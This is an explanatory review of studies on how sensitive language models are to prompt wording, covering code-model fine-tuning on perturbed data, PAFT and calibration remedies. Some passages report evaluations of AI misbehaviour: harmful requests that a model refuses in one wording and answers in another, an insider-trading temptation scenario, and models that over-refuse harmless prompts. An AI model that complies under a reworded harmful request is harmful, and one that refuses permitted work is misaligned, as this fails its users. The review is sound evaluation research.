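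Using the same wording in both tests avoids that mistake, but the change might still be specific to that wording. Fine-tuning could lower the rate for one firm name and raise it for three others. As a control, the team also runs reworded prompts on both models and checks whether the rate changes in the same direction for every wording. It also repeats the original wording as a baseline.

Some of Aithos' full rewrites may change the temptation as well as the wording. In the published sample, the position's loss grows from 7% to 8%, and the announcement in the inside tip is now due tomorrow. The name changes don't have this problem. All 36 formulations also describe the same dilemma, so they provide little evidence of how the models would act in another. A safety check needs several scenarios, each worded in several ways.

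In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 370 harmful requests, each in a standard wording and four altered ones meant to keep the same intent. The average rate of unsafe answers changed little between wordings, and most of the statistically significant changes were reductions. Yet for 5% to 13% of requests, depending on the model, the standard wording got a safe answer and at least one other wording got an unsafe one. When the team repeated the standard wording five times at temperature 0 on two of the models, no request changed from safe to unsafe, so the changes those two models showed between wordings came from the wording.

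Like other all-or-nothing measures, the count of newly unsafe requests depends on the number of wordings, so both models must be tested on the same wordings. A judge rated 82% to 94% of the altered requests as keeping their original intent, depending on the type of alteration. Excluding the rest barely changed the results for the three models the paper reports.

### Reporting the direction of change

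A model that complies with every harmful request is perfectly consistent. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the requests into those a model refuses in every wording, those it complies with in every wording, and those with mixed outcomes. An invented example with 100 harmful requests shows why a release check needs this split:

| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses in every wording | 80 | 2 |
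| Mixed | 15 | 3 |
| Complies in every wording | 5 | 95 |
| Output consistency | 85% | 98% |

Output consistency rose by 13 points while the model's safety behaviour collapsed. The team should also compare results request by request and count the changes in each direction. In Zhou and colleagues' test of GPT-4o mini, for instance, 24 requests became unsafe under one type of alteration and two became safe.

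These counts don't measure how harmful each answer is. Fraser and colleagues scored the toxicity of replies to hate-speech requests and found that training on Dolly made Mistral's replies more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. The average toxicity of Llama's replies changed much less, although it fulfilled more requests. One of its replies was counted as fulfilling a request for insults but contained only a vague remark about the economy. Someone should read the newly harmful answers before deciding how much they matter.

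*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that a model can also get a perfect harmfulness score by refusing everything, so it looks safe if the test has no harmless prompts. Zhou and colleagues included 250 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. For 6% to 18% of these prompts, a model answered the standard wording but refused at least one other wording. The team didn't repeat the harmless prompts unchanged, so some of these refusals may be noise.

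Counting how often a model refuses harmless requests helps evaluators interpret a fall in harmful answers. In tests by Hawkins and colleagues, Qwen3 0.6B gave fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning, but it also complied with fewer harmless requests. The team suspects that the model's general quality had declined, so the fall in harmful answers may not reflect an improvement in safety.

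## Code models fine-tuned on clean and on perturbed data

Fine-tuning made Choi's smaller Qwen3 models less sensitive to wording, even though each training run used only one instruction. A team that wants a model to handle typos and rewordings could also include them in the training data. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, tried this on models that write code. They made 33 fine-tuned versions of each of six models, training one version on clean data and 32 on perturbed data. Their scores show that fine-tuning on clean data produced nearly all of the improvement in robustness, although they conclude that perturbed data makes a model more robust and only slightly lowers its performance on clean data.

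### The training data and the tests

The five distinct starting models are StarCoderBase with 1 and 3 billion parameters, CodeGen with 2 billion, DeepSeek-Coder with 1.3 billion and CodeLlama with 7 billion. The team counts CodeLlama twice because it trained one copy at 32-bit numerical precision and another at 16-bit.

The clean training set has 30,087 programming requests with answers, more than half of them in Python. The perturbations alter only the wording of the request, not the code. There are nine, at three levels:

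- Character level: typos, swapped letters and changed capitals.
- Word level: added synonyms, substituted synonyms and changed word endings.
- Sentence level: translation into another language and back, a change to the past tense and a change to the future tense.

Thirteen of the perturbed training sets contain only altered requests. There is one set for each of the nine perturbations, one for each level and one that mixes all nine perturbations. Another 15 sets combine clean and perturbed examples. The perturbed share is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, with three random draws at each share. The last four sets vary in size, from a quarter of the original size to three times it.

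He, Vero and colleagues (2024) developed the training method in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* to help models write code with fewer security flaws. Liu and colleagues used only the general programming data from that project. They trained all the weights of StarCoder 1B and DeepSeek-Coder but used LoRA for the other models. They also trained CodeLlama for five passes through the data instead of two, at a learning rate 50 times higher.

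The tests are HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of Python problems, of which the team used 161 and 427. A HumanEval problem gives the model the start of a function, including a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and a program checks whether the function returns the right values. Pass@1 is the percentage of problems for which a single answer passes every check. More generally, Pass@*k* gives credit if any of *k* answers passes. The perturbations change the description and leave the checks alone. If *Cₖ* is Pass@*k* on the clean problems and *Pₖ* is Pass@*k* on the perturbed ones, the study's relative degradation is

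$$\frac{C_k-P_k}{C_k},$$

with *k* set to 1.

All the scores in the paper come from HumanEval, which may be easier than MBPP. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reprints the text of ReCode, an earlier robustness benchmark for code, which reports that MBPP's more varied problems were harder.

### How much the perturbed data added

Each pair of scores below gives Pass@1 on clean problems, then on perturbed ones. RD is relative degradation, and all figures are percentages.

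| Model | Before tuning | After clean data | After perturbed data | RD before | RD, clean data | RD, perturbed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder 1B | 15.3 / 3.0 | 21.3 / 17.9 | 20.2 / 17.7 | 80.4 | 16.0 | 12.4 |
| StarCoder 3B | 20.2 / 3.1 | 25.3 / 23.6 | 24.3 / 23.8 | 84.7 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| CodeGen 2B | 14.3 / 4.7 | 13.8 / 14.3 | 14.2 / 14.7 | 67.1 | −3.6 | −3.5 |
| CodeLlama 7B, 32-bit | 28.7 / 3.2 | 35.4 / 25.4 | 33.0 / 29.3 | 88.9 | 28.2 | 11.2 |
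| CodeLlama 7B, 16-bit | 28.6 / 3.1 | 37.9 / 31.3 | 37.5 / 33.0 | 89.2 | 17.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 49.4 / 20.2 | 51.5 / 45.2 | 50.0 / 42.4 | 59.1 | 12.2 | 15.2 |
| Average | 26.1 / 6.2 | 30.9 / 26.3 | 29.9 / 26.8 | 78.2 | 12.8 | 8.2 |

The results for perturbed data seem to come only from the models trained on the mix of all nine perturbations, because StarCoder 1B's figures match the scores reported for that version elsewhere in the paper. If so, these averages compare six fine-tuned models with six others and leave out the remaining 186.

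The average score on perturbed problems rose from 6.2% to 26.3% with clean training data and to 26.8% with perturbed data. Clean data therefore accounts for 20.1 of the 20.6 points gained. Perturbed data added about half a point, and the score on clean problems was one point lower. (Multiplying the average clean scores by one minus the average relative degradation gives perturbed scores of roughly 5.7%, 26.9% and 27.4%. These are only approximate, because the average of several ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages.)

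The benefit looks larger when measured by relative degradation, which fell by more than a third, from 12.8% to 8.2%. Part of that fall comes from the lower clean scores. StarCoder 1B's relative degradation improved from 16.0% to 12.4%, yet the version trained on perturbed data solved fewer clean problems and slightly fewer perturbed ones. In an earlier comparison of code models, *Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (Liu, Foundjem and colleagues, 2025) ranked models first by their scores on perturbed prompts and used relative degradation only to separate models with similar scores. By that rule, training on clean data was marginally better for StarCoder 1B.

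The half-point gain also depends on counting CodeLlama twice. If its two versions count as one model, the average gain falls to 0.1 points, and without CodeLlama it becomes a loss of 0.6 points. CodeGen and the two StarCoder models each change by less than 0.6 points, the value of one problem in a 161-problem test.

CodeLlama gains 3.9 points at 32-bit precision and 1.7 at 16-bit. But the two versions trained on clean data differ by 5.9 points on perturbed problems, although they started out almost equal. Either precision has a large effect or results vary considerably between training runs. Liu and colleagues say that five random seeds gave consistent results, but they don't publish the scores for each seed.

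On the average scores, perturbed training data is the better choice only if more than about 65% of requests contain perturbations. The threshold is about 38% for the 32-bit CodeLlama, while for StarCoder 1B and DeepSeek-Coder clean data is better whatever the share of perturbed requests. Results may differ for other tasks. Alajrami et al. (2025) found that perturbed instructions in the training data improved scores on language tasks in some cases.

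Neither kind of score would show damage outside programming. When He and colleagues gave CodeLlama ordinary instruction tuning on programming data, its HumanEval score rose from 28.6% to 36.8%, but its score on MMLU's academic questions fell from 39.8% to 27.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

### Why the starting models collapse

Before fine-tuning, every model except DeepSeek-Coder solved 14% to 29% of the clean problems but only 3% to 5% of the perturbed ones. Misunderstanding the altered descriptions is unlikely to explain such a large drop, because some of the edits barely obscure the meaning. For example, StarCoder 1B fell from 15.3% to 2.3% when only the capitalization changed, and to 3.4% under the sentence-level edits.

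Perturbations that change a prompt's meaning probably explain only a little of it. In the paper's example, the original task is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a threshold, and the altered description could mean that every pair must be that close. But the examples of correct results below the description show which meaning is intended. People who checked the altered prompts in *ReCode* (2022) judged that over 90% had kept their meaning.

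A more likely explanation is that the models often failed to produce code in the expected form. After an odd description, a pretrained-only model may write a comment, more description or a different function instead of the requested code. The test software cuts off the answer at certain markers, such as a new line beginning with "#" or "class". An answer that started with one of these would leave the function empty and fail the tests, even if the model could have solved the problem.

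CodeGen's scores support this explanation. Fine-tuning on clean data raised its score on perturbed problems from 4.7% to 14.3%, but left its score on clean problems about the same (14.3% before and 13.8% after). Because the data had no added typos and CodeGen got no better at clean problems, it could probably read the perturbed descriptions before fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues also ran samples through Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style, which gives some direct evidence of malformed output. For CodeGen on perturbed problems, Pylint found eight syntax errors (code that Python can't read) before tuning and none afterwards. However, the samples seem to have differed in size. Pylint warns once for each readable file that has no description at the top, and it gave 12 such warnings for the starting model, 22 for the version trained on clean data and four for the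 version trained on perturbed data. If nearly every readable file got this warning, the first sample had about 20 files and Python couldn't read 40% of them. Counting syntax errors may also miss many of the formatting failures, because an empty function is valid Python.

CodeLlama's score can change a lot with the form of the test. In the group's 2025 tests, CodeLlama before fine-tuning solved 5.5% of HumanEval's unaltered problems, compared with 28.7% in the 2026 study. On another set of prompts in 2025, changing the indentation raised its score from 18.9% to 56.1%. Liu and colleagues concluded that CodeLlama is sensitive to tabs and spaces. Changing only the layout can't have made the problems easier to understand, so the lower score understated what the model could do.

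The tuned models may also have had an easier test. In the earlier project, He and colleagues gave pretrained-only models just the start of the function, but gave tuned models an instruction describing the task as well. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they used the same prompts, but their clean scores for CodeLlama before and after tuning are close to those from the earlier project. If they did use them, each tuned model's prompt contained the description twice, and one copy may have been free of perturbations. Part of the fall in relative degradation from 78.2% to 12.8% would then come from the change of prompt.

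A team can separate these explanations by running the starting model with the tuned model's prompt as well as its own. It should also sort the failures into empty answers, unreadable code, and working code that returns the wrong values. Only the last group gives much evidence that the model misunderstood the request.

### Whether a robust starting model stays ahead

DeepSeek-Coder was the most robust starting model, with a relative degradation of 59%, compared with 89% for CodeLlama. It was still more robust than CodeLlama after training on clean data (12.2%, compared with CodeLlama's 28.2% and 17.4%). After training on perturbed data, CodeLlama had the lower relative degradation, at 11.2% and 12.0%, compared with DeepSeek-Coder's 15.2%.

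Choosing CodeLlama on that basis would be a mistake. DeepSeek-Coder still solved 42.4% of the perturbed problems, while the two CodeLlama versions solved 29.3% and 33.0%. When trained on clean data, DeepSeek-Coder had the highest scores in the table on both clean and perturbed problems, even though it has less than a fifth of CodeLlama's parameters.

The different training methods make it hard to say why perturbed data helped CodeLlama and hurt DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder 1B, the two models whose weights the team trained in full, scored lower on perturbed problems after training on perturbed data than after training on clean data, while all four LoRA versions scored higher. The gap is under half a point for three of the six, so this is only weak evidence that the training method matters.

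DeepSeek-Coder may have had a head start because it was already instruction-tuned, and so had learned to respond to requests. That would explain why it collapsed less than the others. Its makers released both a pretrained-only and an instruction-tuned version, and Liu and colleagues list the model only as DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, without saying which one they used.

Across the six rows of the table, a starting model's relative degradation correlates at 0.56 with its relative degradation after training on clean data, and at only 0.09 after training on perturbed data. With so few models, neither correlation is distinguishable from zero. The starting model's clean score was a far better predictor. It correlates with the tuned model's score on perturbed problems at 0.98 after training on clean data and 0.97 after training on perturbed data.

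For most of the starting models, scores on perturbed problems are of little use in predicting scores after fine-tuning. In five of the six rows, scores began between 3.0% and 4.7% and ended between 14.3% and 31.3% after training on clean data. CodeGen began highest of those five and ended lowest. A developer choosing a pretrained-only model to fine-tune can therefore shortlist candidates by clean scores, briefly fine-tune each one, and run the perturbation tests on the fine-tuned models.

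### Which perturbations helped, and on which tests

The paper gives a full set of scores for only one model, StarCoder 1B. Each column is a version trained on different data, and each row is a test:

| HumanEval problems | Clean data | Character level | Word level | Sentence level | All nine mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.3 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 20.7 | 20.2 |
| Character level | 14.3 | 15.6 | 14.5 | 15.2 | 16.6 |
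| Word level | 18.4 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 17.6 | 18.5 |
| Sentence level | 18.9 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 |
| Mixed | 17.9 | 14.5 | 15.0 | 17.5 | 17.7 |

Training on any of the four kinds of perturbed data raised the score on character-level edits, so some of the benefit carried over to perturbations that weren't in the training data, though not reliably. Training on character-level edits lowered the scores on word-level and sentence-level edits, and training on word-level edits lowered the score on word-level edits from 18.4% to 16.5%. The mixed data gave the best score on character-level edits and almost the same scores as clean data on the other perturbed tests.

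Ranking the versions by relative degradation gives a different order. The version trained on word-level edits has the lowest relative degradation on three of the four perturbed tests, mainly because its clean score is so low. For StarCoder 1B, sentence-level training reduced the score on clean problems the least and gave the highest score on sentence-level edits, although Liu and colleagues consider it the weakest kind of training.

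The same happens among character-level perturbations. Liu and colleagues recommend training on changed capitals because the version of StarCoder 1B trained that way did consistently well. However, it beat the version trained on clean data only on changed capitals, scoring 16.3% against 14.8%. It scored slightly lower on typos (17.3% against 17.5%) and swapped letters (18.1% against 18.7%).

### What the statistical tests establish

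Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired results. It ranks the differences within pairs by size, adds up the ranks of the positive and negative differences separately, and takes the smaller sum, *W*. A small *W* means nearly all the large differences have the same sign.

Fine-tuned models consistently had less relative degradation than their starting models (*p* ≈ 2 × 10⁻²¹, 120 pairs). This comparison does not show that fine-tuning on perturbed data worked better than fine-tuning on clean data.

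Other tests do compare the two kinds of training data. Over 24 pairs, perturbed data gave significantly lower relative degradation when the training edits were at the character level (*p* = 0.00096), at the word level (0.0039) or mixed (0.00085), but not at the sentence level (0.46). The 24 pairs apparently come from testing the same six models on four test sets, so they aren't independent, and the *p*-values are probably too small. When the team used only the mixed test set, which left six pairs, none of the four kinds of perturbed training data had a significant effect (*p* = 0.09 to 0.56). With six pairs, the lowest possible *p*-value is 0.031, which requires all six differences to have the same sign. With mixed training data, only four of the six differences had the same sign.

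The team also grouped the results by test set and reported a *p*-value of 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the character-level set. That is impossible with 24 pairs, for which the smallest possible value is 2/2²⁴, or about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. The published *W* of 32 implies a value near 0.0003, so the exponent is probably a misprint. The team chose not to correct for running four statistical tests. With a simple correction, the values for the word-level, sentence-level and mixed sets (0.025, 0.049 and 0.014) would all fall short of significance at the usual threshold. All these statistical tests also use relative degradation as the outcome, so a lower clean score can contribute to a significant result.

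### How much perturbed data to use

Liu and colleagues recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the training examples. In that range, clean scores were less than 5 points lower than with training on clean data. CodeLlama benefited most, at 70%, where its relative degradation fell by about 20%. Liu and colleagues describe that 20% as a relative reduction in one place and as percentage points in another.

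Robustness didn't rise steadily with the share of perturbed examples. It also depended on which examples were randomly selected for perturbation, and the best share differed between models. The team chose the range of shares by comparing results on HumanEval, the same benchmark it used to report results, so anyone adopting that range should check it on new problems.

Doubling the training set to about 60,000 examples, with 60% of them perturbed, reduced relative degradation by 25% to 35% on average for four of the six starting models and left their clean scores stable. Tripling the original set brought little further benefit except for CodeGen. But doubling the examples also doubles the number of weight updates, and the study includes no model trained for equally long on clean data, so the extra training could account for some or all of the improvement.

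## Training on varied prompts to reduce the drop

Adding perturbed requests to the training data raised the code models' scores on perturbed problems by only about half a point more than clean data did. *PAFT* (Wei, Shu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger benefit on multiple-choice tests. Its method, prompt-agnostic fine-tuning, keeps changing the wording around the training examples so that the model can't rely on any one version. Later studies got less favourable results when they tried similar training on unfamiliar tasks and compared it with remedies that need no training.

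### What training on one prompt does

In ordinary SFT, a team puts every example into the same template. The model can then learn to depend on its details, such as the word "Question" before the text. Choi's product-search models, for example, each did best on the wording used in their own training.

Wei and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on four datasets with more than 450 prompts, before and after ordinary SFT. Typically, fewer than 10% of the prompts came close to the best accuracy. In one example, two prompts that differed by one word gave accuracies of 86.3% and 66.9%.

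Their main results show that the tuned models were steadier than the starting model, although they conclude that training on a fixed prompt undermines robustness. They tried four ways of choosing the single training prompt on each of five tests, and the standard deviation across test prompts fell in all 20 cases. Training on one fixed instruction also made Choi's smaller Qwen3 models steadier. Ordinary SFT therefore seems to leave some of the sensitivity in place, but these results give little sign that it adds any.

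The choice of training prompt still matters. On Winogrande, where a model picks the noun that fits a gap in a sentence, the tuned model's mean accuracy over the same 50 test prompts ranged from 66.8% to 78.2%, depending on the training prompt. Training on the prompt with the highest accuracy on the training set gave the lowest mean. Wei and colleagues don't report repeated training runs, so chance may explain some of this range.

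### How PAFT works

PAFT uses the same training examples and answers as ordinary SFT. Only the text around each example changes:

1. Ten language models write prompts for the task. They write half of them after seeing human-written examples and half without examples, which gives more variety and some poor prompts.
2. The team divides the prompts at random into 400 for training and 50 for testing.
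3. Training starts with a randomly drawn prompt and uses it for *K* consecutive steps. It then draws another prompt, and so on for *T* passes through the data.
4. The team tests the finished model with each of the 50 test prompts, then calculates the mean and standard deviation of the 50 accuracies.

With *K* = 4, the first four steps might use prompt 212 and the next four prompt 37. In the published algorithm, each step uses one example, so three passes through 20,000 examples would take 60,000 steps and 15,000 draws, or about 38 draws for each prompt. Training in batches would take fewer steps and draws. Each example appears three times, nearly always in different wordings.

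### Accuracy, spread and cost

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with LoRA. Besides Winogrande, the tests were HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues), PIQA (everyday physical knowledge) and two levels of RACE, a set of reading exams for schools. ZOPO is a method that searches for the most accurate prompt. Each cell gives the mean accuracy over the 50 test prompts and the standard deviation, in percentage points:

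| Test | Starting model | SFT, human-written prompt | SFT, prompt chosen by ZOPO | PAFT, *K* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 47.36 ± 9.78 | 92.35 ± 2.78 | 92.46 ± 2.43 | 93.83 ± 1.10 |
| PIQA | 74.68 ± 6.24 | 77.87 ± 2.36 | 83.52 ± 2.23 | 89.07 ± 0.53 |
| Winogrande | 45.15 ± 11.78 | 78.16 ± 7.97 | 74.75 ± 3.81 | 81.96 ± 1.15 |
| RACE, middle school | 71.39 ± 7.33 | 79.88 ± 6.32 | 83.50 ± 5.05 | 87.26 ± 2.23 |
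| RACE, high school | 67.62 ± 6.78 | 81.05 ± 4.45 | 82.36 ± 4.53 | 85.17 ± 1.71 |
| Average | 61.24 ± 8.38 | 81.86 ± 4.78 | 83.32 ± 3.61 | 87.46 ± 1.34 |

PAFT's average is 5.6 points higher than that of SFT with the human-written prompt, and its standard deviation is less than a third as large. The paper's headline figures for PAFT (87.57 ± 1.57) are slightly different because they use the best value of *K* for each dataset. Using *K* = 4 for every dataset avoids this selection and hardly changes the result. The 1.57 is presented as the average of five standard deviations, but their average is 1.22.

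The comparison with the starting model is harder to interpret. That model scored 45% on Winogrande, below the 50% expected from guessing between two options, so it probably often failed to reply in the expected form. The tuned models may have had a milder version of the same problem. The tests took an average of 4.75 hours with the model trained on the human-written prompt and 1.02 hours with PAFT. Wei and colleagues attribute the difference to shorter replies. The correct reply is a single letter, so a model that keeps writing has not fully learned the format. A developer could save some of that time by limiting reply length. Hardware may also have affected the times, since the team used four types of GPU.

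PAFT takes little extra compute. Training took an average of 3.12 hours with PAFT and 3.15 hours with the human-written prompt, and writing about 400 prompts for a task took about 11,750 tokens. In most cases, ten good prompts were enough for strong performance.

The test prompts were new to the model but similar to the training prompts, since both came from the same pool. Two of the ten Winogrande training prompts printed in the paper are identical, and others differ only in using "sentence" or "statement". A random split of this pool will probably put near-copies in both the training and test sets. The printed training prompts also label the options with capital letters and end with "Answer:". PAFT's small spread is therefore good evidence of stability under similar rewordings, but it doesn't show how the model would handle typos or numbered options.

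### The same idea on unfamiliar tasks

Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026), in *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, ran a harder test, in which the questions, wordings and tasks were all new. They trained four pretrained-only models, two Llama and two Qwen3, on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task. Each dataset came with several templates from a public collection. The main score was Rouge-L, which measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the correct answer's word sequence appears in the model's answer.

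They compared four ways of arranging the training data. The first used a single template per dataset, as in ordinary SFT. The other three used all the templates. One shuffled them freely, one put every version of an example into the same batch (the group of examples used for a single weight update), and one followed PAFT in using one template per batch.

Using one template per batch helped the small models most. The score on the worst template rose from 0.210 to 0.363 for Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 for Qwen3 0.6B. A single-template model trained for as many steps still did worse, so more training alone doesn't explain the general advantage of varied templates. But for Llama 3.1 8B, several multi-template methods significantly lowered the score on the worst template. The gap between the best and worst templates remained large under every method, at 40% to 57% of performance.

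Putting all versions of an example into one batch produced a narrower gap than using one template per batch, but mainly because the best scores fell. A team that looked only at the gap would have chosen the wrong method. Sadrieh and Štefánik attribute the lower scores to conflicts between templates. When they calculated the update for each template separately, some updates raised a weight while others lowered it for 57% to 64% of the weights. Five unrelated updates would conflict in this way on about 94% of the weights. The average cosine similarity between the templates' updates was 0.54, so they still pointed broadly the same way.

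The study also tested two methods that add a penalty to the ordinary training loss. PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for two versions of a prompt. CoIN brings the model's internal vectors for equivalent prompts closer together and pushes apart those for prompts that look similar but mean different things. Both usually did no better than the best simple arrangement of the data, although CoIN had the highest average for Qwen3 8B, and PPCL did best for Llama 3.1 8B when the team scored accuracy by ranking the answer options. In the Llama models, PPCL made the probabilities more similar on the validation data, but this advantage disappeared on the new tasks.

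If the starting model is strong, worked examples in the prompt may be nearly as good as training. With four examples, the untuned Qwen3 8B averaged 0.660, compared with 0.634 after single-template training and 0.673 after the best multi-template training. Its worst-template score was 0.469, close to the best multi-template methods, which scored 0.477 to 0.485. However, the examples make every request longer, whereas training is a one-time expense.

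### Remedies that leave the weights alone

Having a model write out its reasoning barely reduced the drop in Brittlebench, but some other remedies that need no training work better. Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, compared several with LoRA training on eight open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They used 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks and changed only the format, such as separators, spacing, capitals and the labels on answer options. The baseline was the starting model with two worked examples in the prompt, and the team tested five methods against it:

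- Batch Calibration corrects a model's general preference for some answers. It subtracts each answer's average log probability over a batch of questions.
- Template Ensembles run each question in five formats and average the probabilities of the answers.
- Sensitivity-Aware Decoding replaces random tokens in the input and penalises answers whose probability varies a lot when it does so.
- LoRA with format augmentation trains on examples in varied formats, much as PAFT does with wordings.
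- LoRA with a consistency loss adds PPCL's penalty for differences between formats.

Seleznyov and colleagues count four methods in the published version, apparently leaving out the consistency loss. The consistency loss had a larger spread and lower accuracy than LoRA with format augmentation on every model, in line with the weak results Sadrieh and Štefánik found for PPCL.

In this study, spread means the highest accuracy minus the lowest over ten formats. When the test data resembled the training data, these were the results for the three main contenders:

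| Method | Spread compared with the baseline, eight models | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Batch Calibration | Significantly lower for 6 | Higher for all 8 |
| Template Ensembles | Significantly lower for 4 | Lower |
| LoRA with format augmentation | Lower for 1, higher for 1, no significant difference for 6 | Much higher |

Batch Calibration also adds little computation, since it needs no training and no extra runs. To see why it works, suppose a model classifies four film reviews, the first two positive and the last two negative, and we subtract its log probability for "negative" from its log probability for "positive". In one format the differences are 2, 1, −1 and −2, so all four answers are right. Another format adds 1.5 to each, giving 3.5, 2.5, 0.5 and −0.5, so the model wrongly classifies the third review as positive. Batch Calibration subtracts the average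 of these four numbers, 1.5, which restores the original values and the right answers.

The same step can do harm when one answer is much more common than the other. If three of four reviews are positive and the differences are 2, 2, 0.5 and −1, the uncalibrated answers are all correct. Subtracting the average, 0.875, makes the third difference negative, so the model gets that review wrong. When Seleznyov and colleagues altered their tasks so that 90% of the examples belonged to one class, Batch Calibration fell from an average rank of 2.6 to 3.2 among five methods (including the baseline but not the consistency loss), behind the baseline at 2.7. LoRA stayed first at 1.7. These ranks use a correlation between predicted and correct classes, because a model can get high accuracy on such data by always choosing the common class. A team that filters messages for rare cases of harassment should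 therefore test calibration on data with a realistic proportion of harassment.

The team tested the LoRA models under two other shifts. New combinations of familiar format elements hardly changed accuracy or spread. But training on about 50,000 examples from an outside dataset lowered accuracy on the 52 tasks to below the untuned baseline's, even though the formats varied as before. The high accuracy in the main test therefore depended heavily on training on examples of the same tasks.

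Seleznyov and colleagues' main results look much worse for varied training than PAFT's, but the two studies made different comparisons. In PAFT, Wei and colleagues compared training on many prompts with training on one, while Seleznyov and colleagues compared a model trained on many formats with an untuned model. Because they didn't also train a model on a single format, their results can't isolate the effect of variety. Their starting models were already instruction-tuned and had two examples to copy, which left fewer formatting failures for training to fix. They also had at most 1,000 training examples per task, while PAFT used 20,000.

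LoRA could also be part of the problem. In *MedFM-Robust* (2026), models fine-tuned with LoRA degraded nearly twice as much on corrupted images as models with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. Those models mark out regions in medical images, so a team can't use the result to predict how the two methods will compare on its own prompts, but it is a reason to test both.

How the model gives its answer also affected stability. Gemma 2 9B had a typical accuracy of 66% with probability ranking and 55% when it wrote its answers, and its standard deviation across formats rose from about 1.5 points to 16. The written answers had to match the correct label exactly after some clean-up, so formatting failures probably caused much of the difference. Seleznyov and colleagues found that the steadier way of choosing tokens on long mathematics problems depended on the model.

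### GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3

Seleznyov and colleagues also tested two large models from spring 2025, on ten of the 52 tasks. The results describe models of that date, and later ones may behave differently:

| Model and method | Accuracy | Average spread, points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, two examples | 56.3% | 16.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, two examples | 60.5% | 19.0 |
| GPT-4.1, two examples | 62.4% | 3.2 |
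| DeepSeek V3, two examples | 74.1% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1, majority vote | 62.5% | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, majority vote | 74.2% | 2.8 |

GPT-4.1 was only 1.9 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but its spread was about a sixth as large. On these tasks, a buyer could not have predicted the spread from accuracy. Changing the format could still shift the two large models' scores on individual tasks by 8 to 10 points.

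Customers of a closed model often can't see its probabilities, so the team replaced the averaging in Template Ensembles with a majority vote. This reduced the spread in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. Voting is also less vulnerable to one bad format. Suppose a question has two options, and four formats give the right one a probability of 0.6 while a fifth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.482, so averaging picks the wrong answer, while the vote picks the right one by four to one. The developer has to pay for several runs per question.

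### Correcting a corrupted instruction

Another option is to repair the prompt before the model uses it. A team at Imperial College London tested this on instructions for three classification tasks. Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, used Llama 3 8B Instruct and Flan-T5 Large. An automated search looked for the typos or word replacements that lowered accuracy most, so this was an adversarial test. The table gives relative degradation, averaged over models and tasks:

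| Remedy | Character edits | Word replacements | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 17.4% | – |
| Replace words to make the instruction more probable | 11.0% | 18.2% | −16.3% |
| Vote over several rewritten instructions | 3.7% | 13.0% | 33.3% |
| Train internal vectors to match the clean instruction | 5.3% | 11.3% | 33.8% |
| Model corrects the instruction once | 1.6% | 13.0% | 41.7% |
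| Model corrects it repeatedly | 1.5% | 12.5% | 44.3% |
| Model trained to correct, used repeatedly | 3.0% | 7.2% | 59.2% |

Asking an untuned model to correct the instruction removed most of the damage from typos, and training made the model slightly worse at correcting them. Training helped with replaced words, which are harder to repair because the instruction may have lost some of its meaning. In the paper's example, "Evaluate the sentiment" became "Estimating the emotion".

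The trained version may do better partly because it was trained on text similar to the test. Its 2,900 training pairs came from two collections of perturbed text, and one of them, PromptBench, also supplied the test instructions. The search also seems to have been run on models without any remedy, so it didn't select for edits that the correction step would miss.

A developer only has to correct a fixed instruction once, but correcting errors in users' messages takes an extra model call for every message. A correction step can also change correct text, such as an unusual product name, so the team should also test it on clean messages.

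### Rewarding agreement between versions

Most of the training methods above need correct answers. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trains on the model's own majority answer instead. The model answers each question under every version of the prompt. If more than half of the answers agree, training raises the probability of that answer under all versions; otherwise it skips the question. A further penalty moves the model's probabilities under versions that produced a different or less confident answer closer to its probabilities under the versions that produced the majority answer most confidently.

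On 11 datasets, this raised agreement between prompt versions by an average of 11.62%, apparently in percentage points. It also raised the average F1 score, which combines how many of the true cases a model finds with how often its findings are correct, by 8.94%. Training on the majority answer without the further penalty raised F1 by 8.36%.

Agreement and F1 also rose on formats not used in training. When Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 pairings and agreement in 64. The method suits a company that has many past requests but few correct answers to train on.

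### Training on several question formats

Rewording a multiple-choice question leaves the answer among the options, but converting it to another format changes the form of the correct reply while testing the same fact. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reworded each question and also converted it into a true-or-false statement, a fill-in-the-blank sentence and an open question. They count a format as solved if the model gets at least two of three paraphrases right.

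The table gives results for GLM4 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. The last column is the share of questions solved in all four formats among those solved in at least one:

| Training | Solved in at least one format | Solved in all four | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.69% | 12.08% | 15.75% |
| Multiple choice only | 81.57% | 12.09% | 14.82% |
| All formats for a random 30% of questions | 90.41% | 16.95% | 18.75% |
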